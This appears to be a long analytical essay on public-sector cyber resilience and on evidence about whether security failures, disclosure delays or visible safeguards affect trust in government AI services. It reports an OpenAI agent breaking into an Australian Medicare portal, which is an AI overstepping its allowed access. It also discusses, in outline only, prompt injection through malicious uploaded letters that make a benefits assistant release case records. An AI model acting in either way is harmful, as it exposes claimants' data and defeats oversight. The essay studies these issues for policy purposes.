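A control can prevent an attack only if somebody has put it in place. In *Government cyber resilience* (2025), Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) examined departments' progress. Under the government's GovAssure scheme, independent reviewers assess important systems against an NCSC framework. By 2024 they had looked at 58 critical systems and found significant gaps, with several basic controls at low levels of maturity. Some of the problems were in asset management, monitoring and response planning, all of which the CSF also covers.

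Departments also had at least 228 legacy systems (old technology that is hard to maintain), and the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. One in three cybersecurity posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff. An agency in this position needs people to work through its existing list of outcomes more than it needs another list.

The NAO's findings are evidence against self-assessment more than against frameworks. A department can easily believe, wrongly, that it monitors a system, and an outsider can reveal the mistake by asking to see last week's alerts. The Australian National Audit Office's work on incident management supports the same conclusion.

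Legal duties don't remove the problem. Australian agencies must follow a binding privacy code, yet the Australian National Audit Office found Services Australia only "partly effective" at managing the privacy of clients' information, with deficiencies in risk management, record-keeping and privacy impact assessments. Supporters of a legal duty can fairly say that the code gave the auditors specific requirements to check, but a law alone probably won't ensure that agencies comply.

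These audits show that agencies often don't fully follow a framework, so a breach at an agency with a security policy is poor evidence that the framework doesn't work. None of the audits measures how many attacks the missing controls would have stopped.

### Why AI standards have no track record yet

There has hardly been time to collect results on AI standards. ETSI's European Standard is only a year old, NIST's profile for AI is still a draft, and the EU's security duties for benefits systems haven't begun. For now, any estimate of the share of failures that one of these documents prevents would be a guess.

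Time alone won't show whether a standard helps. Researchers would need to know how many AI systems were in use, which of them met the standard, and how many incidents each group had. Reporting laws could supply the incident counts, but without the other information, researchers couldn't tell whether ten breaches among compliant systems was a good result or a bad one.

A government could learn more by introducing a standard in stages. If it wanted 200 town councils to meet ETSI's standard for their AI assistants, it could choose 100 by lottery to start this year and have the rest start next year. The lottery would avoid the selection effect, because careful and careless councils would be equally likely to go first.

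Serious incidents may be too rare for a comparison of this size. If one council in 100 has a serious AI breach each year, each group would have about one a year on average, and even if a standard halved the risk, its effect would be impossible to distinguish from chance. The government could instead send the same testers to both groups with the same malicious letters and count how often each council's assistant opened a stranger's record. The testers would have to use new letters each time and keep them secret, or councils would soon learn to block only those letters.

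## Do security failures lower public trust?

A town council's assistant could fail such a test without any claimant hearing about it. If the failure became public, claimants might lose trust in the assistant, the council or government as a whole. Most research on security failures measures only trust in government, and some of it measures just one part of that trust, confidence that the government can stop the next attack.

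### The attack on a Düsseldorf hospital

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. On the night of 9 September 2020, ransomware encrypted thirty servers at Düsseldorf University Hospital and cut staff off from patients' data. The hospital had to send a 78-year-old patient who needed emergency surgery to another hospital about 30 kilometres away, and the patient died soon afterwards. Newspapers linked the death to the attack, but investigators later found that the attack was not a direct cause.

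Three weeks after the attack, Ryan Shandler and Miguel Alberto Gomez surveyed 707 residents of the surrounding state, North Rhine-Westphalia. They asked which of several events had recently happened in Düsseldorf. One was the ransomware attack, and the others, such as a fire at the city library, were invented. About 58% picked the attack, and the researchers counted them as "exposed" to it, meaning only that they knew about it. Most had probably never been patients at the hospital.

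The survey then asked how confident people were that the German government and its security agencies could prevent future cyberattacks, including lethal ones and attacks on critical infrastructure. Answers ran from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely).

People who knew about the attack differed from the rest in age, gender and income. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers matched similar people from the two groups and dropped those without a match, which left 595. Among these, confidence was 0.200 points lower in the group that knew about the attack. The scale is five points long, so the gap is 4% of its length. The confidence interval runs from -0.372 to -0.016, so the true gap could plausibly be almost twice as large or close to zero.

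Matching can balance only the differences that researchers measure. People who follow technology news were more likely to have heard of the attack, and they may already have doubted the government's defences. The researchers calculated that only an unusually large unmeasured difference could cancel the emotional effects they found. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't replace knowing what the same people thought before the attack.

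Gomez and Shandler state the result much more strongly in *Cyber Conflict and the Erosion of Trust*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. They describe a "sharp and enduring" fall in trust, with 83% of respondents reporting some loss and 32% an almost total loss. But a single one-week survey can't show that a loss endured. The scale also measured people's confidence at the time of the survey, so someone who had never believed in the government's cyber defences would have given a low score too.

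### Can anger and dread explain the fall?

The researchers think emotions explain why confidence fell. They used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the routes by which it might have happened. For each emotion, they estimated how much higher it was among people who knew about the attack, and how much confidence changed with each extra point of that emotion. Multiplying the two gives the effect through that emotion:

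| Emotion | Difference among people who knew | Change in confidence per point of emotion | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.493 | +0.135 | +0.067 |
| Dread | +0.163 | -0.370 | -0.060 |

Dread lowered confidence, while anger raised it, perhaps because angry people rally behind their government against a common enemy. Anxiety didn't differ significantly between the groups or affect confidence.

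They argue that confidence fell overall because dread lowers it more than anger raises it. One point of dread does have a larger effect than one point of anger, but knowing about the attack was associated with three times as much extra anger as extra dread. The two effects on confidence therefore almost cancel out, with a sum of about +0.006.

Dread therefore can't explain the fall. If the total effect is -0.200 and the two emotions contribute +0.006, the remaining effect is about -0.206, slightly more than the whole fall. Some people may have calmly concluded from the hacking of hospitals that the government is bad at preventing such attacks. Or the people who knew about the attack may have been less confident to begin with.

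It is also unclear whether the attack caused the dread. The questions about dread covered general attitudes, such as whether people found cyberspace deceptive. Someone who already felt this way might pay more attention to news of a cyberattack.

The researchers suggest that governments may want to encourage public anger so that dread doesn't spread. The arithmetic gives little reason to think that managing dread would restore much confidence. Encouraging anger would be a bad policy even if it worked, because it would raise trust in the government without fixing anything.

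Their other advice, that authorities should be more open with the public, is better. They asked everyone who knew about the attack four further questions, such as where the hospital was and how the incident ended. People who could answer more of them felt less dread, and their confidence fell less. "It's the lack of information that scares them," Shandler concludes in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024).

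This is plausible, but the researchers did not choose who learned the details, so calm people may have been more willing to keep reading about the attack. When the researchers tested knowledge of the details on its own, it had no significant effect on confidence. A benefits agency should still tell claimants exactly which records a thief reached, so they know whether to change a password or watch their bank account, but it shouldn't count on this to restore their trust.

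### Three experiments that found no loss

An experiment avoids this kind of selection effect because the researchers decide who sees an attack. *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust* (Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti, 2024) reports survey experiments with 607 people in the United States, 594 in the United Kingdom and 627 in Israel. Participants saw simulated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and then answered questions about their emotions and political attitudes.

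The attacks did not lower trust in the government's ability to protect people in any of the three countries. In the United States, they raised that trust by making people angrier. This fits the Düsseldorf study's finding about anger, although the two studies' overall results are opposite.

Samples of this size can miss a small effect. If each country's participants formed two equal groups, and their answers on a six-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a true fall of 0.2 points, as in Düsseldorf, would be statistically significant only about half the time. The chance of missing it in all three countries would be about one in ten. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence against a large fall in trust, but weaker evidence against a small one.

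### Why the results might differ

One difference is that the Düsseldorf attack was real. People had seen reports of a death and could imagine themselves in an ambulance headed for a hospital that couldn't treat them. Participants in an experiment know that the simulated attack will end in a few minutes. Simulations may therefore produce weaker reactions than real attacks do, although they did make Americans angry.

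Local exposure is a less convincing explanation for lower trust. *Trust at Risk* (2024), which also draws on 707 German respondents after the Düsseldorf hospital attack, found that political trust was highest among people closest to the attack and lowest among those furthest away. The paper suggests that distant people relied on an abstract and exaggerated idea of what had happened, while people nearby could see that daily life continued. That may be right, but city residents might also have trusted the government more before the attack, which is hard to tell without an earlier survey.

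The questions probably don't explain much of the difference either. Both studies were mainly about whether the government could protect people. The German one asked specifically about preventing cyberattacks, though, and someone could lose confidence that the government will stop hackers but still trust it to protect the country in other ways.

Timing might matter more. The experiments measured reactions soon after participants saw the attack. The German survey began three weeks after a real attack and about a week after news coverage peaked. Anger might raise support for a government at first and then fade, while doubts about its competence remain. Nobody has tested this by repeatedly asking the same people about their trust after an attack.

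Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In *Fear over facts*, Dor, Shandler and colleagues surveyed a panel immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital. People who already considered cyberattacks threatening became significantly more worried by them. The researchers attribute this to *motivated reasoning*, in which people interpret events to fit what they already believe. They measured perceived threat, not trust, but surveying people before the attack is a big improvement on the Düsseldorf study. If trust works similarly, a breach at a benefits agency might mostly affect claimants who already distrusted its computers.

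The simplest explanation is that one attack has a small effect on trust in government, and that the German study partly measured differences that existed before the attack. The experiments are better evidence on whether an attack causes a loss of trust, because their design deals with such differences directly. Neither kind of study suggests that a single attack usually makes trust in government collapse.

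### Trust in a digital system

Evidence from elections is more relevant to AI, because voters have to trust the technology as well as the people in charge. Schneier, DeMattee and Shandler (2025) report that just reading about cyberattacks reduced trust in the electoral process. They argue that even a failed attack can do this. There is no evidence that anyone has broken into voting machines and changed votes, but a failed attempt can still alarm people who don't understand how the machines work.

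Similarly, most claimants can't inspect a benefits assistant, so they may have trouble telling a blocked attack from a successful one. If the agency announced that it had stopped 500 malicious letters, some people would conclude that its defences worked, and others that it was unsafe to upload anything.

Elections are only partly comparable to a benefits assistant. People argue about elections partly because one side loses, and politicians have reasons to encourage doubts about the result. A claimant who uses an assistant can sometimes check its answer against her own bank statement. The election research makes it more plausible that security failures reduce trust in a digital service, but it doesn't measure how much trust a benefits assistant would lose.

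### When a government AI system makes a mistake

The best experiments on failures of government AI study errors rather than attacks. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total. In one, participants read an article, based on a real case in Arkansas, about a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for Kentucky would be to make similar mistakes.

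People were readier to assume that one algorithm's failure applied to another algorithm than to assume the same of human employees. On average, they rated Kentucky's algorithm 5.32 out of 7 and its human employee 4.84. Longoni and colleagues call this *algorithmic transference*. They found it both in a representative American sample and among people who had worked or trained in technology, and scoring well on a quiz about AI didn't prevent it.

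Their explanation is that people see algorithms as much alike. In one study, they told some participants that the algorithms had little in common. The expected chance of failure for another algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the figure for a person. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the extra information should not have changed a general dislike of algorithms.

Three more studies asked whether people would use a public service after learning of a failure in the same kind of service elsewhere. Higher numbers mean that people thought another mistake was more likely, or that they were less willing to apply:

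| Service | Likelihood of another mistake: algorithm | Likelihood of another mistake: person | Reluctance to apply: algorithm | Reluctance to apply: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.77 | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Cash support for families | 5.24 | 4.24 | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Consumer complaints | 5.32 | 4.40 | 4.36 | 3.56 |

These results matter more to a benefits agency than answers to a general question about trust, because people who don't apply may go without money they are entitled to. However, everyone in these three studies read about a failure. The comparison therefore shows that an algorithm's failure puts people off more than a person's does, but not how willing they would have been if they had read about no failure. The participants were also only imagining that they needed benefits, and people who urgently need the money may apply whatever they think of the algorithm.

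Another study was more hopeful for agencies, finding that people expected no more mistakes from an algorithm under human oversight than from a person working alone. An agency could abuse this finding by advertising an overseer who has no time to check anything, which would make claimants feel safer without reducing their risk.

It is unclear whether an attack would lower trust in an AI assistant more or less than a mistake would. People might blame the attacker and keep trusting the assistant. But they might also dismiss one wrong calculation as bad luck, while a successful attack shows that somebody knows how to control the assistant.

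Longoni and colleagues consider it unjustified to assume that government algorithms are alike, because agencies buy or build them separately. The assumption is more reasonable for assistants built on large language models, since many agencies may rent the same model, and some attacks work on models from different companies. A claimant who hears that a hidden instruction compromised one agency's assistant might reasonably worry about another's, at least until the second agency explains what its assistant can access.

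No published experiment seems to have shown people a prompt injection attack on a public service and then measured their trust in its AI separately from their trust in the agency. The closest available evidence is on errors.

### The breach, the delay and the blame

When people hear about a security failure, they usually learn that someone got into a system, how long the organisation took to say so, and who was responsible. Each of these can affect trust, and a survey about the incident as a whole can't separate their effects.

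The Medicare breach shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a security failure on trust from the effect of late disclosure. An OpenAI agent got into the portal in June, but the public didn't hear about it until 24 September, so the break-in couldn't have affected public trust before then. People learned of the break-in and the delay together, and Kobie (2026) put Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay in the headline, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*. Someone who became angry with OpenAI that day might have forgiven the break-in if the company had disclosed it sooner.

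Information Age then reported on the government's own delays. An Australian who followed the affair could have lost trust in OpenAI for its agent's behaviour, in Services Australia for leaving a weakness on its website, or in the government for reacting slowly.

Fast disclosure may lower trust at first, because more people hear about an attack they might never have noticed. In the Düsseldorf study, confidence was lower among people who had heard about the attack. That is a poor reason for an official to keep quiet, because trust that depends on claimants not knowing about a theft is misplaced, and if the secret came out later, the agency would have to answer for both the theft and the silence.

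*Trust after Times of Cyber Crisis* (2025) uses repeated rounds of interviews to study what happens after cyber crises in the public sector. It finds that attempts to repair trust have potential, but that an organisation's response can provoke a backlash without a solid communication strategy. Interviews are good for finding out why an apology failed, but they can't show how many members of the public lost trust or how long it took to return.

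*Shaken to the core* (Searle, Renaud and van der Werff, 2024), which examines trust inside organisations, explains that blame is often unclear after a breach. People form their own theories about who is at fault, and these affect what they do next. If a claimant uploaded a landlord's letter that tricked a benefits agency's AI assistant, the agency could blame the landlord, the supplier could blame the agency for giving the model too much access, and the agency could reply that the model should have ignored the letter. The claimant might even blame herself for uploading it.

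People may also blame AI less than they would blame a person, yet still expect it to fail again. Longoni and colleagues describe earlier research in which people were more forgiving of a company when an algorithm had caused harm, because they held the algorithm less responsible. Other research found that discrimination by an algorithm caused less moral outrage than discrimination by a person. A survey could therefore find little anger at a benefits assistant even though hardly anyone wanted to use it again, and an agency that tracked only complaints would miss that reluctance.

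### Opinion in Australia after the Medicare breach

No pollster appears to have published results on whether the Medicare breach changed Australians' trust in AI or in the government. Such results might have settled part of the question, since the breach involved a government website, an AI agent and weeks of news coverage.

A new poll would be difficult to interpret. Distrust of AI brands such as OpenAI was already growing before the breach became public, according to Roy Morgan's *Bunnings is Australia’s most trusted brand; but distrust continues to grow*, so part of any increase between June and December may just be the earlier trend. OpenAI has also apologised since the breach, and the government announced plans in November for an AI safety regulator, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported. A poll taken now would measure reactions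 to the break-in, the delay, the apology and the promise of regulation together.

The case also differs from an attack on a benefits assistant because here the AI was the intruder. People could reasonably become more afraid of AI agents without thinking any worse of an assistant that answers questions about housing payments. They might also support the government more strongly against a foreign company. So a fall in trust in OpenAI would be poor evidence about trust in public-service AI.

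### How far the evidence applies to AI

Findings about confidence in government apply only weakly to trust in AI. They suggest that people will react to news of an attack, and that anger and fear may push them in different directions, but they don't provide a usable estimate of how much trust an AI system would lose.

The Düsseldorf attackers locked ordinary hospital servers, and the survey asked whether the state could prevent more attacks. Whether a benefits claimant would give a particular AI assistant her landlord's letter is a different question. If criminals attacked the assistant, she might trust the government more but AI less, and refuse to use the assistant.

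Trust in an agency and trust in its AI assistant are not completely separate, as the Thai study of trust in government AI showed. A breach that badly damaged trust in the agency would probably also damage trust in the assistant somewhat. But the experiments by Matzkin and colleagues suggest that a breach may not badly damage trust in the agency in the first place. For now, preventing harm to claimants is a much stronger reason to secure an AI system than preserving trust.

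### A study that could answer the question

A good experiment would give people different news stories about the same benefits agency. One group would read about a change to its opening hours. Three other groups would read that somebody had obtained 2,000 case records, either because a thief copied the database, because a hidden instruction caused the AI assistant to release them, or because a caseworker emailed them to the wrong address. The records would be equally sensitive in all three stories.

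Within each of the three breach stories, half the readers would learn that the agency told claimants after two days, and the other half that it took three months. The stories would also vary in whether an investigation blamed the agency or its supplier. A lottery would decide who read which version. The researchers could then separate the effects:

| Effect of | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Hearing about a breach | Readers of the breach stories and readers of the ordinary story |
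| An attack on AI in particular | The tricked assistant and the copied database |
| Late disclosure | Three months and two days |
| Blame | The agency at fault and the supplier at fault |

All participants would answer separate questions about the assistant, other government AI, the agency and the government as a whole. The researchers should also measure behavior, for example by asking participants to choose between uploading a sample letter and waiting for a phone call, because people can report distrust in a survey and still pick the faster service.

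With the same assumption about how much answers vary, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points would require about 565 people in each of the four groups, or about 2,260 in all. The comparisons of delay and blame would use everyone who had read a breach story, so they would also have enough people.

This kind of experiment couldn't show how a real breach affects trust months later. To find out, researchers could survey the same claimants at several agencies every three months and wait for a breach to occur. Suppose average trust in the assistant fell from 4.0 to 3.5 at an agency that had a breach, and from 4.0 to 3.8 at similar agencies that didn't. If trust would have fallen by the same 0.2 points at the first agency without the breach, the breach accounts for the other 0.3. Later surveys would show whether the gap closed.

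Agencies could add their own records of how many people use the assistant, upload documents or give up halfway through a claim. These figures cost little to collect and don't depend on what people say about themselves. The surveys would have to start before the next breach, because agencies can't go back and measure how much claimants trusted the assistant before it.

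## Does visible protection raise trust in government AI?

The OECD already has a baseline of this kind for whole countries. In its 2025 Trust Survey, it asked people what they expected of government agencies that use AI, and it published the results in 2026. Australia took part, so the next round could show whether opinion changed more there after the Medicare breach than in other countries.

The survey lists six things that agencies might achieve with AI and asks people how confident they are in each, on a scale from 0 to 10. The OECD counts answers from 6 to 10 as confident, 5 as neutral and anything lower as not confident. These are the averages across its member countries:

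| Agencies using AI will... | Share of people who are confident |
|---|---|
| Tailor services better to individual needs | 43% |
| Reduce costs | 42% |
| Keep human oversight and the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Treat people fairly and without bias | 35% |
| Be open about how and where they use AI | 34% |
| Protect personal information from unauthorised access or misuse | 32% |

Security comes last. Thirty-five percent of people were not confident in any of the six, and 22% were confident in five or six. In an earlier OECD survey, from 2024, 44% were confident that governments would use AI to assess benefit applications only when it was safe and trustworthy to do so.

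Many of these answers are probably not firm opinions. Up to a quarter of people gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, and only 40% thought they understood AI well enough to explain it. The question was also about how agencies could use AI in the future, so people were not rating a service they had tried.

The survey also found that 52% of people expected a public agency to use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, 20 points higher than the figure for protecting information when agencies use AI. The gap can't be attributed to AI alone, because the first question is about the agency's own honesty and the second also covers break-ins. A claimant could easily think that the benefits agency is honest but bad at preventing data theft.

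### What goes with confidence in government AI

The OECD used a regression to find which other opinions are associated with confidence in government AI. A regression estimates how much an outcome differs between people who differ in one factor but are alike in the other factors included. Here the outcome is how many of six expectations a person is confident in. The regression accounted for country, age, education, knowledge of AI, trust in the national government and civil service, and every opinion about public governance in the survey.

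| People who think the government is likely to... | Extra expectations in which they are confident |
|---|---|
| Regulate new technologies appropriately | 0.75 |
| Balance the interests of current and future generations | 0.40 |
| Reduce greenhouse gas emissions | 0.39 |
| Cooperate with others on long-term issues | 0.38 |
| Use personal data only for legitimate purposes | 0.25 |

Confidence in regulation is the strongest of these, but knowledge of AI matters about as much. People who feel able to explain AI were confident in 0.74 more expectations than people who don't know what it is. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2024 survey in Portugal that also points to regulation, finding that openness and firm rules mattered most for trust in the AI that public bodies use.

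None of this shows that better regulation would raise trust in government AI. In the table, the belief about cutting greenhouse gas emissions has a stronger link with confidence in government AI than the belief about data does, even though cutting emissions has no obvious bearing on whether a chatbot is safe. The most likely reason is that people differ in how well they expect governments to do most things. The OECD similarly suggests that people may be judging whether government can handle difficult problems in general.

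The regulation question also gives AI as its example of a new technology, so it partly overlaps with the question about whether the government will use AI well. Causation could also run the other way, if people who like AI assume that the rules for it will be good.

The weak link with data handling doesn't show that security is unimportant either, because the question was about honest use rather than protection from attackers. The regression also compares people with the same level of trust in the government, so it would leave out any effect that good data handling has on optimism about government AI by raising that trust.

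### Telling people about safeguards

Experiments can deal with these problems by randomly choosing who learns about a safeguard. The closest to a test of visible security is a Belgian study, *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest told people about three federal AI projects, one to spot damaged roads, one to predict tax fraud and one to follow crowds at events through their phones. Everyone also read that independent experts had questions about privacy and data security.

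Some participants then read about safeguards. One was a permanent, tamper-proof record of every attempt to access the data, so that the government could always find out who had seen it. Others included civil servants who would check the AI's results before any decision, extra checks for discrimination, independent lawyers to supervise the projects, and a promise that every decision could be explained.

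The safeguards made very little difference. Information about fairness and the access record together may have had a small positive effect, but Kleizen and colleagues did not consider it reliable. People's existing attitudes predicted their answers much better. Those who worried about privacy trusted the projects less, supported them less and were less willing to share data. One person recalled losing benefits because a computer had mixed up a date of theirs with a parent's, and reading a paragraph about access records is unlikely to outweigh an experience like that.

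The researchers' interviews suggest why. Officials and their private partners expected people to trust a project if its technical, legal and ethical work was good. Non-governmental organisations mostly judged a project by their general idea of how government AI works, including what they knew of past scandals. If claimants think the same way, improving one assistant won't do much for a benefits agency's reputation, at least not quickly.

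This is fairly good evidence that a short announcement won't raise trust, but it doesn't test every kind of visible protection. The projects were hypothetical, and the access record relied on a blockchain, which few people understand. The promise came from the government whose AI was in question. A record of who opened the data can help identify a thief only after the theft, so some readers may have had good reason to be unimpressed.

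Bad news has a much clearer effect. In the experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, 1,198 people in the UK each read three stories, about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Chance decided whether each story described human officials, an AI system with its benefits, or the same AI system and benefits followed by a paragraph about one problem. The researchers had registered their predictions and analysis before they collected any data. These are the average scores from 1 to 7:

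| Story | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with its benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| The same, but the government can no longer manage without the AI | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| The same, but decisions are hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| The same, but nobody knows how the AI decides | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about benefits raised trust by half a point, and adding a single problem then lowered it by about a full point. The benefits may also have looked too good because the story about human officials was unflattering. In the welfare version, applicants waited four to six weeks and officials overlooked documents.

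Results for welfare differed somewhat from the average. The benefits of AI raised trust in welfare uses by 0.67 points. Compared with the slow human system, the paragraphs about dependence and challenges lowered trust by only 0.24 and 0.20 points, which could be due to chance. Only the paragraph about unexplained decisions clearly lowered it, by 0.40 points. People may be more willing to tolerate AI's faults where the existing service is bad, though this is a guess.

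The trust questions were about whether the government acts in citizens' interests and makes quick and good decisions, so they measured trust in government, not in AI. The question about AI itself was whether the state should use more, less or the same amount of it. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people who had read about a problem wanted less. None of the stories included a security safeguard, so we can't tell from the experiment whether one would have restored any of the lost trust.

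### Asking for less data

An agency can also protect people by collecting less about them, which is easier to notice than encryption. *AI-driven public services and the privacy paradox* tested this in Austria in 2019 with 1,048 people, a sample representative of the country by region, gender and age. They read about a city's chatbot app that answers questions, books appointments and takes feedback. One version needed access to the phone's microphone and location. The other also needed the calendar, Wi-Fi details, device ID and call information.

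The extra permissions made no significant difference to how many people said they would download the app, even among those who worried about privacy. The researchers call this a *privacy paradox*, meaning that people say they care about privacy but don't act on it when they face a particular choice.

The paradox is only partial, because people with stronger general concerns were less likely to want the app. For someone with a 50% chance of downloading it, one more point of concern would cut the chance to about 44%, while rating the app one point more useful would raise it to about 73%. Worried people may have decided against such apps in general, without considering the list of permissions.

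The study could also have missed a small effect. If about half of the participants would have downloaded the app, a true fall of three percentage points would have been statistically significant only about one time in six. *Does Reluctance to Share Personal Data Reduce Citizen Demand for Personalized Services* (2024) found that requiring people to share personal data reduced their interest in a hypothetical scholarship or health check by 2.6 to 3.0 points, while describing the services in detail raised interest by 4.5 to 5.5 points. The offers did not mention AI. The two studies are therefore compatible, and both suggest that usefulness matters more than the amount of data.

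Alishani and Homburg (2025), in *When citizens meet the chatbot*, ran a similar test in Estonia, where people are used to dealing with the government online. In the summer of 2024, they had 1,058 people read two stories, one about a virtual assistant that explains how to renew a passport and one about an assistant that finds medical help and books an appointment. The assistant asked for more or less information, and it either explained its answer in plain language or didn't explain it.

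Neither difference affected people's intention to use the assistant. All four estimated effects were below 0.1 on a seven-point scale, and the margins of error rule out anything much larger than 0.2. Intention was significantly linked to trust in the technology but not to trust in the government, which is another reason to measure the two kinds of trust separately. Privacy concerns mattered slightly for the medical assistant but not for the passport one, perhaps because people have more to lose when they describe their symptoms.

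However, these estimates hold constant how useful people found the assistant and how much they trusted the technology, and people apparently rated both after reading each story. If an explanation made people more willing to use the technology by raising their trust in it, the estimates would miss that effect. The study therefore shows only that explanations had no effect on intention apart from any that came through trust or perceived usefulness.

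That may help explain why it differs from *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, in which Dutch participants used a mock version of a real police system that makes recommendations to citizens. In the first experiment, with 717 people, any kind of explanation raised trust and made participants more likely to follow the recommendation. Trying a system may also bring out effects that reading a story about one doesn't.

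The Austrian and Estonian experiments are also of limited use to a benefits agency, because an app that books appointments needs much less from users than an assistant that requires a landlord's letter and access to a case record. People might ignore the difference between two and six phone permissions but still notice a request for their medical history.

### Seals, certificates and registers

A certificate might raise trust more than a promise because a third party issues it, but the evidence is mixed. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in *In seal we trust* that seals on an AI system generally had no effect on trust, but that trust rose among people who trusted the issuing institution. If a claimant already distrusts the state, a seal from a state body probably won't reassure her about the state's chatbot. A seal from a consumer group or disability charity might, provided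 the group had the expertise to check the system.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tried formal verification, which is a stronger assurance than a seal. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. For example, a proof could show that an automated financial adviser will never recommend a risky portfolio to anyone who asks for a safe one.

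The study asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money. Each person got one of four advisers: an automated one with no further information, an automated one certified by a reliable agency, an automated one with a formal proof that it would consider their preferences, or a certified human. The level of assurance had almost no effect on trust. The typical investment in this sample was larger with the formally proven adviser, at €65,000 compared with €50,000, but the difference may be due to chance.

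Participants then learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed, and this changed their trust substantially. But one result is a poor guide to quality, since a good adviser can lose money in a bad year. It is an even worse guide to security, because an assistant can give perfect answers for months before an attacker uses hidden text to make it reveal a stranger's record.

Other experiments have found that a simple label does raise trust in AI and willingness to use it, for both serious and trivial decisions. Scharowski (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, reports from interviews that labels can ease worries about privacy and data protection but are less able to ease worries about a model's performance. This is mildly encouraging for security labels, which are mostly about protecting data.

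A "trust tipping point", which Tausch and colleagues describe from earlier research, might explain the conflict. A label raises trust in a system that people doubt, but once they trust the system enough, another label adds nothing. Government AI may well be below that point, since few people expect it to protect their information. If so, a label could do more for a benefits assistant than it did for an adviser in an imaginary bank. This idea needs testing with real claimants before anyone relies on it.

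A label can also raise the wrong kind of trust. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" didn't significantly change their judgements of three specific situations, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, even though a car has no goodwill towards its driver. Ryan feared something similar from the phrase "trustworthy AI", although the effect here came from a single text about cars.

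Compliance with standards may also affect trust less than other qualities do. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, varied five features of imaginary AI companies, including standards and guidelines, and found that transparency and benevolence had the largest effects on trust. People might react differently to a public agency that they cannot leave.

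The effect of audits and public registers on trust is harder to judge. According to the OECD, Spain made algorithmic audits compulsory in 2024 for AI in its justice system, along with registers that cover fairness, accuracy and transparency. The OECD gives no measure of their effect on trust. Security is not among the three topics, so a court's AI could presumably have a complete entry and poor access controls. Very few claimants would look up a register. Its main readers are likely to be journalists, welfare advisers and researchers, and any effect on public trust would depend on what they found and whether people believed them.

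### More trust or better judgement?

All these experiments test whether a safeguard makes people trust AI more. A better aim, following O'Neill's argument, is for people to trust secure systems more than insecure ones. Irlenbusch's (2026) review of economic experiments, *Human Trust in AI*, likewise starts from the premise that AI's value depends on whether people rely on it appropriately. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) examines the prior question of how accurately people judge a system.

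The difference matters a great deal for certificates. Suppose 80 of 100 benefits assistants would resist a set of malicious letters. A strict assessor who tests them with the letters might certify 72 of the 80 secure assistants and 2 of the 20 insecure ones. A lenient assessor who only reads the paperwork might certify 76 of the secure assistants and 19 of the insecure ones.

| | Strict certificate | Lenient certificate |
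|---|---|---|
| Certified assistants that are secure | 72 of 74 (97%) | 76 of 95 (80%) |
| Uncertified assistants that are secure | 8 of 26 (31%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

The claimant can learn a lot about an assistant's security from the strict certificate but nothing from the lenient one, because an assistant has the same 80% chance of being secure with or without the lenient certificate. But the two might look identical on a website, and a survey could easily find that both raise trust by the same amount. In that case, the lenient certificate would have done harm by making people more willing to upload their letters to 19 insecure assistants.

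Researchers could test whether a security label helps people choose between two assistants, one secure and one not. They would give people accurate information about both and count how often they choose the secure one. The label would pass only if people chose the secure assistant more often with it than without it. The same test would work for a register entry or a published audit.

Some kinds of visible protection would let claimants check for themselves how their records are used. The agency could show each claimant a list of every time a person or program had opened her record, with the reason. She would recognise her own question about rent and might well notice a look-up at three in the morning. The Belgian participants only read that such a list would exist and that the government could consult it. Seeing the list would give a claimant a way to catch a failure, whether or not it made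 her trust the assistant more. The agency would need to protect the list as carefully as the record, since an abusive partner who saw it could learn which office she had visited.

### A reason to trust, or a condition people notice when it is missing?

Working security may do little to raise trust in government AI, while news of a failure may lower it, much as passengers rarely choose a bus because its brakes work but would refuse to board if they heard the brakes had failed. This would explain why the Belgian safeguards had little effect, while in the British experiment a paragraph about problems had a clear effect, as did news of an algorithm's failure in the work of Longoni and colleagues.

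This explanation fits less well with the OECD survey. Passengers ignore the brakes because they take them for granted, but only 32% of people are confident that government AI will protect their information. Most of the others can't be taking security for granted. If they doubt it, a description of good safeguards should be welcome, so the Belgian result needs another explanation. Perhaps people didn't believe the government, or didn't understand what the safeguards would do. The finding that seals work when people trust the issuer suggests that disbelief is at least part of the reason.

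*Trusting Humans or Bots* (2025), a Chinese experiment with 318 people, supports the idea that security can help trust from other sources extend to government AI. Participants saw more risk in government chatbots than in human staff. Their trust in the government carried over to the service more strongly with a chatbot than with a person, but only when they thought the chatbot's risk was low. The experiment didn't vary any safeguard, so it can't show that better protection would make people see less risk.

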